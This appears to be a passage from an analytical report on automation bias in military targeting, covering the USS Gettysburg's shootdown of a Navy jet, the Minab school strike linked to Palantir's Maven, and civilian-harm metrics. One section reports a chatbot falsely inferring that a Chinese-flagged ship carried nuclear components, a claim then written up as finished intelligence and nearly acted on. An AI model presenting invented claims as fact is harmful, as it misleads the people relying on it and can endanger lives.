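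The target experiments give another reason to doubt that asking people for a first answer stops them from deferring to a machine. Holbrook's participants had to give their own answer before they heard the robot's, and they still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if the robot had answered first, but neither experiment tested that. Asking for a first answer does at least create a record of what the person thought, which would help investigators after a mistaken attack.

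Forced checks also take time and patience. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that the measures that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating, and that too much interruption can worsen performance. An operator facing a missile may have no time for them. Research on whether haste itself increases automation bias is mixed, however, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, and the effect may depend on the task.

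Tesla tried to force drivers to pay attention in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars for a software update. The update added more prominent warnings and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation into the steering system and the update. Kahn and colleagues report in their study of automation bias that nobody yet knew how well the changes worked, and that drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions.

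A remedy that makes people more suspicious of all advice may do as much harm as good. If it halved how often Holbrook's students switched when they disagreed with the robot, the loss from a robot that guessed would fall from about 13 percentage points to 6. But the gain from a robot that was right 90% of the time would also fall, from about 10 points to 5. A useful remedy has to make people reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

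Who takes part in an experiment also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. This may partly explain why the West Point cadets, who expect to make such decisions one day, differed from the civilians.

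Experts can show automation bias too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is evidence of it in medical diagnosis, and its size seems to vary with the task, the display and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Armed forces can change all three, but to find out which changes help, they would need to test their own operators on the systems they use, with advice that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong.

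## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea shootdown, 2024

Unlike the aids in most of those experiments, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft on the US cruiser Gettysburg kept failing in December 2024, and the people on duty did not know it.

Early on 22 December local time (about 23:25 GMT on the 21st), the Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Within about a minute it fired another at a second F/A-18. The crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The first jet's two aviators ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile narrowly missed. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw a 152-page investigation, according to Marine Corps Times, and the Navy released a heavily redacted version in December 2025.

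### The return to the carrier

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the Truman's strike group, which consists of the carrier and the ships and aircraft that operate with it. The cruiser had been in the Red Sea for only three days when the carrier's jets first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and it took no part in planning the attack. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, adds that the crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the fighters defending the ships.

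The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. The strike jets had landed by 21:51, but some fighters, tankers and a radar plane were still in the air. People on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier.

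At 23:23 the ship detected two tracks, which operators tagged as "unknown". They were a tanker and a jet it had recently refuelled, descending towards the carrier about five nautical miles apart. An attacking missile would also have flown towards the carrier, so their course alone could not identify them. About a minute later, the crew announced by radio that they were firing at the first track.

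### What the linked systems should have contributed

The cruiser had several systems for recognising a friendly jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes many of the investigators' findings on the condition of these systems. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained several of them in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His claims about that night are weaker evidence because he relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings.

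| Source of information | What it should have contributed | Its condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's own radar | Each object's position, height and speed, but not its owner | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before the shots. |
| Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF | A coded reply that marks an aircraft as a friend | It had failed five times in five hours. |
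| Link 16 | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | The cruiser lost it from about 18:15 until just after 21:00. Investigators also listed a problem with the position and identity reports. |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | A shared set of tracks built from the radar data of several ships and aircraft | Investigators called it deficient. Eyer says it was not working at all. |
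| An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above, reaching beyond the ship's horizon | Its radar had problems. |
| The carrier | Knowledge of which aircraft had taken off and which were coming back | The first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. |

Early in the deployment, the Navy had already identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for exchanging data with other units, according to Business Insider. The degradation affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day.

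The IFF failed in several ways. It sometimes showed an old reply or no Mode 5 reply at all. It also failed to match replies to the shared CEC tracks, or displayed tracks that spiraled. Operators can easily miss intermittent faults like these because a reset may appear to have fixed them.

The strike group's standing orders called for every US ship to have fully working IFF. The crew did not report that evening's five failures to the strike group, so the group's staff did not know that their air-defence ship was having trouble telling friends from enemies.

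The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's control room changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. To them, the two jets were unknown contacts. Some crew members knew the system's faults well enough to describe them to investigators in detail, but that knowledge did not reach the people who had to decide whether to fire.

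### What a missing reply meant

A missing IFF reply is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose enemy missiles never reply and a working IFF system gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply (100% versus 2%). If a fault cuts the friendly reply rate to 50%, a missile is only twice as likely to give no reply (100% versus 50%).

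Suppose that, before checking the IFF, an officer puts the chance that a track is a missile at one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. If he believes the IFF is working, the lack of a reply raises the odds to 50 to 9, or about 85%. If he knows about the fault, it raises them only to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The right decision may differ between the two cases, although the screen looks the same.

The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed may have mattered even more. If it led the officer to start with odds of 9 to 1 that the track was a missile, silence from the faulty IFF would still raise those odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A warning about the IFF alone might therefore not have saved the jets. The crew also needed to know which aircraft were still flying, and they could have asked the carrier.

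These figures are all invented, but they show why "expectation and false belief" was a good phrase for the problem. Marine Corps Times reports that investigators used it for the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working, and that distractions on watch also contributed. That assumption was both mode confusion and automation bias. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised excessive reliance on information from the ship's technology. The crew relied on a system to flag friendly aircraft, and it did not flag two of them.

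### Signs that the jets were friendly

The Washington Times reports that investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the contacts as friendly. Speed was probably one of them. By Shukla's account, the first jet was flying at 300 knots and passing through 2,000 feet when the cruiser fired, and the second was at 5,000 feet. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly at more than 500 knots and stay close to the water. Slow drones were also attacking that night, so speed and height could not rule out every threat, but they did give the crew reason to doubt how they had classified the contacts.

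In Eyer's more dramatic account in Station HYPO, one operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the software. On the carrier, somebody said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to take notice.

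If this account is right, the cruiser's sensors had collected the correct answer at least twice. Later disclosures support parts of it, including the radar reduction, the CEC trouble and a software fault affecting IFF. But the published findings do not confirm what these operators knew or did.

The aviators had no reason to think anyone considered them a threat. They had set up their aircraft for landing, with their electronic-warfare equipment off. The first crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. By the time it turned towards them, they thought their only option was to eject. The second crew saw the explosion, called Mayday and accelerated. The pilot had his hand on the ejection handle when a second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

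Somebody then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer had already noticed friendly markings on a track that others had called a missile. Even so, for almost five minutes the group's battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The aviators' accounts strongly support the finding that units were not communicating well. They are weaker evidence about the cruiser's equipment, because an aviator cannot tell from the cockpit whether a ship has received his IFF reply.

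### The official causes

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, and persisting until they respond.

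The Gettysburg operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before that, the Navy had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

The command structure made this lack of practice more dangerous. An officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters, while the Gettysburg controlled the ships' defensive missiles. Under a system called command by negation, each could act without permission unless a superior intervened. This saves time when a real missile is coming, but it works only if the superior understands what is happening and is quick to object.

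Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have been hard to do if Shukla is right that only about 40 seconds separated the two shots. The nearly five minutes without a cease-fire order are harder to excuse.

The same article quotes the finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake. But information held by several people on different ships may not have reached the captain. Investigators still judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything available to him. They also wrote that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy replaced him in January 2025 and has not said what action it took against anyone else.

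None of the three official causes is an equipment fault. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it lists malfunctions in the IFF and the E-2D's radar among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. It may have been distinguishing mechanical faults from software faults. But the investigators did consider the condition of the IFF, CEC and Link 16 when they judged Hodges's decision, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg.

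This wider problem suggests that the equipment alone was not to blame. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and Business Insider calls the Gettysburg shootdown the most serious of the Red Sea's friendly-fire incidents. Other crews evidently coped with the software, though the Gettysburg's faults may have been unusually bad. Luck also prevented another shootdown in February 2024, when a German warship fired at a US Reaper drone by mistake and a technical malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it.

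The Navy's three causes are credible but incomplete. A working IFF system would probably have saved the jet even with the same poorly prepared crew, because, according to Eyer, the cruiser automatically queries a target before firing and will not shoot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. A better-prepared crew might also have saved the jet by calling the carrier, even with the IFF broken.

### More sensors, but in unknown condition

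The Gettysburg was supposed to be able to combine its own radar data with information from other ships, a radar plane and the jets themselves, as advocates of networked forces wanted. In practice, much of this was missing or unreliable. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well a crew decides when such a network is working, but much better evidence against relying on a network without knowing its condition.

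The hidden faults are connected to the network's design, though. Each extra link can fail unnoticed, and several may fail together. If three systems each miss one friendly aircraft in ten and their failures are independent, all three miss the same aircraft only once in 1,000 cases. But if shared software blocks all three 5% of the time, they miss it together in at least one case in 20. Eyer claims that something like this happened on the Gettysburg, with Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity reports and electronic-warfare messages all getting stuck in the same part of the Aegis software.

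A ship without these systems would not necessarily have been safer for the pilots. Its crew would have had to ask the carrier about every unknown aircraft, which might have saved these two jets. But during a missile attack, the crew might also have fired at more friendly aircraft or waited too long to stop a real missile.

The Navy's technology had improved since the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, when the regional commander had no usable data link for checking the ship's report. The Gettysburg had encrypted IFF and several ways to share tracks. But as on the Vincennes, the crew expected an attack and mistook an approaching aircraft for an attacker, while people elsewhere had better information. In 2003, a failed transponder on a Tornado had helped mislead a Patriot crew. The Gettysburg's IFF trouble was on the ship itself, where the crew had a better chance of discovering it. They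 could have queried an aircraft they knew to be friendly, such as their own helicopter, and checked whether its reply appeared, although an intermittent fault might still have escaped them.

Shukla recommends tighter central control over firing when IFF or data links are known to be unreliable. The recommendation is sensible, but a strike group can follow it only if ships report their faults. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

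The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. The repairs should make this failure less likely, but later versions of the software will have faults too. Eyer writes that the Navy routinely delivers Aegis software with known defects and does not tell crews what they are. If so, the Navy could give each crew a list of those defects at little cost.

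## The Iran war of 2026: the Minab school strike and the false report about a Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the base, and a US intelligence database still listed it as part of the base. US planners had years to find out what the building was, while the crew of the Gettysburg had about a minute to decide what was flying towards their carrier. That spring, US forces also came close to boarding a Chinese-flagged ship because a chatbot had wrongly concluded that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

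In both cases people lost track of *provenance*, meaning where a piece of information came from and when somebody last checked it. Nobody updated the label on the Minab building after it stopped being correct. The claim about the ship was false from the start, but it ended up looking like a finished intelligence report.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, so most of the evidence about what went wrong inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Satellite images, videos and missile fragments are more reliable, but they can only show what stood in Minab and what hit it.

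### The strike

Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school that morning, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the next missile hit that room.

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, carried out the fullest outside investigation and published its report on 17 September 2026. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on an activist site, gives many of the report's details. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base next door. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper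 floor, where children had gone after the first. Just Security counts three missiles and says the last probably landed nearby.

Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images and data, worked out where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, so there is strong evidence that it carried out the strike.

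The number of dead is less certain. The UN mission gives at least 156 and Just Security at least 165. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, gives 168, citing Iranian state media. The UN human rights chief also spoke of a reported 168 in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120, a figure that AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) attributes to Iranian officials. The UN mission could not enter Iran to count the dead itself.

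### An old label and a lost note

Satellite images show the building's change from military to civilian use. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 from the surrounding base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added.

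Bloomberg published two investigations of the strike, in June and September 2026. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises both. According to the investigations, the building work was finished by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

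None of this changed the entry in the military's main intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies US forces with intelligence about foreign militaries, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against recent images. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached much the same conclusion. People briefed on it told the paper investigators still did not know why planners had used old information or who had failed to verify it.

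In June, officials gave Bloomberg part of the answer. They said an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and written remarks about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database planners used for targeting. The remarks stayed there for seven years and never reached the people who prepared the strike. An officer who opened the main entry would have seen a definite label and no sign that a colleague had questioned it. The analysts' doubts about the convoy at Uruzgan were lost in a similar way, between a chat room and a radio, though within minutes.

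There may also have been more general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a July CNN report in which three sources described warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it. If they are right, people in the military knew that some of its target data might be out of date, even if nobody knew about this building.

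A database label becomes less reliable with age, but it usually looks the same as when someone entered it. Suppose that 1% of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use each year (an invented rate). About 96 of every 1,000 labels that were right ten years ago would now be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%), compared with about ten of every 1,000 that somebody confirmed a year ago. At any such rate, a planner needs the date of the last check as well as the label.

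### What Maven did

US and Israeli forces both used Palantir's Maven platform in the war, according to five people who spoke to the Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven works. It combines satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, and the software can suggest targets, help rank them and match them with weapons and fuel. It also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

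According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials also said that people trusted the software too much. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, although it is not clear why.

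If that account is right, the officers at Central Command made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Skitka's students made such errors with an aid that usually alerted them to problems, whereas the officers seem to have relied on a warning that their software was never designed to give.

Such a belief can make a doubtful record seem reliable. The ten-year-old label from the earlier example has a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a user thinks that Maven flags nine out of ten outdated records and never flags a current one. For that user, the lack of a flag multiplies the odds by ten, to 90 to 1, or a chance of about 99%. But if Maven flags no outdated records, the lack of a flag is equally likely whether the label is right or wrong, and the chance that it is right is still 90%.

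At 90%, an officer would have good reason to look at a recent picture before sending a missile, but at 99% he might move on to the next target without looking. The crew of the Gettysburg had similarly read too much into a missing IFF reply.

Maven started from the same outdated label as the planners, so its recommendation wasn't independent evidence about the building either. It would presumably have recommended the site whether the building was still a barracks or had become a school. Just Security warned in the spring that a tool of this kind could make an old mistake look like the result of careful analysis. It raised this only as a possibility, but the officials' later account fits it well.

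In March, officials thought it unlikely that an AI targeting tool had caused the error. That may be consistent with what officials told Bloomberg six months later, because people could have trusted Maven to catch the mistake even though the military label did not come from it.

### Who was responsible

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had gathered intelligence and built target lists over many years. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more material and even an internet search would have turned up the school.

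Albergotti's argument about what software could have done is persuasive, but Maven did not do it. A tool's ability to search the web for every building on a target list helps only if someone has built that search into it or asked for it. Albergotti was also writing in March, before officials had described the excessive trust in Maven, and his sources were not reporting the inquiry's findings.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. This may well be right as a matter of contract, but it doesn't address the complaint that users misunderstood what the product did. A supplier can partly prevent such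 misunderstandings through training and design. Palantir and the Pentagon officials all had reasons to deflect attention from themselves, and without the inquiry's report outsiders can't tell whose account is more complete.

The UN mission held the United States responsible as a state. It found that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or a near miss on the base. This doesn't mean that planners knew they were aiming at a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as writing that credible civil society organisations thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

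The mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly. It wrote that US forces had aimed at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". In law, recklessness lies between carelessness and intent. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, knowing that a car may be coming, is reckless even if he hopes the road is clear, whereas one who forgets to check a mirror is only careless.

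Much therefore depends on what the planners knew, and the mission had little direct evidence about that. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, lists interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government. The mission also relied on this evidence for its findings on Iran's killing of protesters. The evidence is good support for the finding that the building was plainly a school, but it can't directly show what an officer at Central Command believed. The finding that US forces were aware of the risk is an inference from what they should have checked but didn't.

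The anonymous accounts could support either view. An officer who expected Maven to flag old records may not have seen much risk, which would make him careless but perhaps not reckless. But if CNN's sources are right about the earlier warnings, some people knew the risk and went ahead.

Just Security, writing before the UN mission reported, applied a stricter test for a war crime. It argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that a database error falls well short of that. It suggested that a US court-martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic, if investigators could connect the failure to a particular person. But it agreed with the mission about verification, finding it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data on a fixed building, visible in public satellite images, with the duty to do everything feasible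 to verify a target.

According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the UN mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other press accounts of the mission's report do not mention this. If this is true, the planners had a more recent reason to attack than an old label, and the outdated database would be only part of the explanation.

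The US government has not accepted responsibility. In March, President Donald Trump said he thought Iran had carried out the strike. In June, he cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and he later told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. But according to a July report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

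The White House dismissed the UN report as the work of a council that spouts "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In these replies, neither disputed what the building was or what had hit it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress to publish the military's own inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the military's report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

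### Whether the old label would have led to the strike without Maven

The mistake in the database predated the war, and Maven did not cause it. According to Albergotti, the compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades. The New York Times describes the Revolutionary Guards' navy as a top target of the campaign, so planners working from paper folders would probably also have wanted to hit its base in Minab. They would have taken the building's status from the same database entry.

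Bad records could lead to mistaken strikes long before software like Maven existed. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

But slower planners would have been less likely to hit this building that morning. Without software that reduced hours of work to minutes, they might have prepared a shorter list for the first day and left Minab for later. A delay of even one day could have saved most of the children, because parents and teachers were unlikely to keep a school beside a naval base open once the bombing had started. The principal was already sending pupils home when the second missile hit. This is speculation about what people would have done, but speed could have led to more deaths even if it did not change which buildings US forces eventually attacked.

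Officials told Bloomberg that the pace of the opening assault, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had left less time for extra confirmation. Albergotti's sources said that people usually recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison for the Minab target.

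That procedure can fail even when nobody is in a hurry, because a reviewer who sees only the current image has no reason to suspect that a wall is new and so won't ask for the comparison that would reveal it. A computer should first compare earlier and current images of every target, and people should then examine the targets that have changed. The planners had too little automation for this task, as did the staff at Bagram before the Kunduz strike.

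A basic human check would not have taken long either. If it takes five minutes to compare a target's label with a recent image and a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take one person about 83 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over eight hours.

Officials gave Bloomberg similar staff numbers for Central Command's civilian-harm team, which they said had shrunk from ten people to one. Across the department, such teams had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, leaving fewer than 20 people. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Captain Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, denied that only one person was doing this work but would not give another figure, according to TribLIVE. The same article quotes a former Pentagon worker who said the no-strike lists were known to be out of date and that work on updating them had stopped under Hegseth.

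Maven made those job cuts easier to tolerate, though it did not cause them, because a small staff could still produce a very long list of targets. The military could have used some of the hours saved on each list to check the targets, but the people in charge chose to attack more targets sooner.

They also had more freedom to slow down than the Patriot crews or the captain of the Vincennes, who thought they were under attack. The United States chose the day it attacked Iran, and the building in Minab was not going to move. Commanders may have good military reasons to hit many targets at once, before an enemy can hide its leaders and launchers. Those reasons are much weaker for a building whose label nobody had confirmed for years, and commanders could have left such buildings off the first day's list.

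Maven was in use, and if the officials are right, misplaced trust in it contributed to the strike. It is much harder to say whether the software made the decision worse. Even without Maven, the old label might well have led to an attack on the building, though quite possibly not while it was full of children.

### New checks after the strike

The main change on record since the strike is more software. Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some users had wrongly believed that Maven already did roughly this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

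Whether the new features would have saved the school depends on what data they can access. Software that only rechecks the main database would find a consistent military label and flag nothing. To catch the error, it would need recent images, public maps or the separate system that held the analyst's note. Any of these could have exposed the problem at Minab, because the evidence there was so plain.

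A report that the software has "caught some anomalies" also doesn't show how many it misses. Suppose it checks 1,000 old records, of which 96 are wrong, and catches 90% of the wrong ones. It finds about 86 mistakes, which is a great improvement, and misses about ten. Because people tend to check a reliable aid less, those ten may get less scrutiny than before. Armed forces could measure how many mistakes get through by planting known errors among the records and counting how many the software and its users find between them.

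The changes on the human side are much less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a review of intelligence connected with the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools played, and by September the Pentagon had not answered publicly. Until it does, other forces that use similar software can't learn much from the inquiry.

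### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to help assess a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly inferred that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. CNN reported the episode in September, and Torpey calls the claim a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

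The wrong guess would have done little harm if it had stayed on an analyst's screen, but AI then helped write it up as a finished intelligence report, and the US military prepared to send armed personnel aboard the ship. A closer check stopped the operation before they boarded. If they had boarded, a frightened crew or a nervous boarding party could have started shooting on a ship flying the flag of China, a nuclear power.

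Intelligence staff normally distinguish raw material, such as an intercepted message or a tip, from finished intelligence, which analysts have compared with other sources and judged. The format of a finished report is useful to a busy commander because it suggests that analysts have already done this work. That used to be a fair assumption, because such reports took time and skill to write. A language model can produce the same format in seconds, whatever the quality of the contents.

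Suppose a headquarters receives 100 finished reports a month, all of which analysts have properly checked, and two are wrong. Now suppose staff use AI to produce another 50 that look the same but that nobody has checked, and 20 of these are wrong. Readers now see 150 similar reports, of which 22 are wrong, so the error rate has risen from 2% to about 15%. They can't tell which reports to doubt unless each one shows where its claims came from.

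Software that summarises documents can cause a milder form of this problem. If a model leaves out the date of an old entry, or drops the word "possibly", the reader loses what he needs to judge the entry. Maven's language models summarise documents for the people who plan strikes, though no account suggests that such a summary played a part at Minab.

AI's part in the mistake is clearer here than at Minab, because the chatbot produced the false claim itself, whereas Maven received one that people had left in a database. An analyst working without a chatbot might still have become suspicious of the ship, but would have had to cite a document, a source or a picture to support the claim that it carried nuclear cargo. The mistake also did far less harm, because people caught it in time.

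### The checks at Minab and on the ship

The table compares the two cases. The Minab entries come from public images and from what anonymous officials told reporters, and the ship entries come from press reports.

| | Minab school | Chinese-flagged ship |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The building was part of a naval base | The ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran |
| Origin of the claim | A database label that had been true until about 2013–2016 | A chatbot's inference, which was never true |
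| What made it look reliable | An official database entry and a recommendation from Maven | The form of a finished intelligence report |
| Last known check of the facts | An analyst's note in 2019, which did not reach the planners | A closer check shortly before the boarding |
| Result | At least 156 people dead | The boarding did not take place |

The two mistakes called for different checks. An officer who traced the Minab label to its source would have found a real intelligence agency and an entry that had once been accurate. He could have discovered the error only by checking the entry's date or looking at the building itself. For the ship, the most promising check was to trace the claim to its source, which was only a chatbot's answer. A new photograph of the deck might not have helped, because nobody can see nuclear components inside a container.

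A boarding may also attract more scrutiny than one missile strike on a list of 1,000. Stopping a Chinese ship at gunpoint is conspicuous and diplomatically risky, so several senior people have reason to ask how good the evidence is. The school was one building in one of many compounds, and nobody involved seems to have thought it unusual. If this is right, software that produces targets in bulk weakens an informal safeguard, which is that people check a decision more carefully when it seems important. Two cases can't establish that, but armed forces could test it by comparing how often reviewers reject targets from long and short lists.

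The ship case also shows that a late check can work even after a false claim has come to look official, but only if somebody has the time to make it and the authority to stop the operation. The officials' account of Minab mentions no one who had been given that job for the building. In both cases, it would have helped to require anyone approving an attack or a boarding to first see the original source of the claim behind it and the date on which a named person last confirmed it.

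## Civilian harm across whole campaigns: Afghanistan, Somalia and Gaza

People remember the attacks on Flight 655, the Kunduz hospital and the Minab school because they went so badly wrong. These cases can show how mistakes happen, but only figures for whole campaigns can show whether mistakes are becoming more or less common. The figures for Afghanistan and Somalia seem to link drones and AI to greater civilian harm, though other things changed along with the technology. For Gaza, there is anonymous testimony about the software but no public record of which strikes it led to.

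### Which figure answers which question

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, spent years studying civilian casualties for the US military. In *Improving Lethal Action* (2014), he separates several measures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Total civilian deaths | How much harm did the campaign do? | Whether forces took more care or just attacked less |
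| Civilian deaths per strike | How many deaths should one expect from an average strike? | Whether one disaster accounts for most of them |
| Share of strikes that harm civilians | How often does a strike harm civilians? | How many people each of those strikes harmed |
| Deaths per harmful strike | How bad is it when a strike harms civilians? | How often that happens |

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan used to report its yearly total of civilian casualties and claim progress when the total fell. Lewis explains the flaw with an example in which civilian casualties fall by 10% while the number of operations falls by half, so the average operation harms 1.8 times as many civilians as before.

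More accurate software can lead to more mistaken strikes if it also lets a force attack more often. If the share of strikes that hit the wrong target halves from 4% to 2% while strikes rise from 100 to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from four to 20. The error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same.

The rate is the right figure for an officer judging whether the software picks targets better, and it has improved. But the danger to people living under the strikes has grown fivefold. Whether the extra 900 strikes were worth making depends on what they achieved and what the force would have done instead, which neither figure measures.

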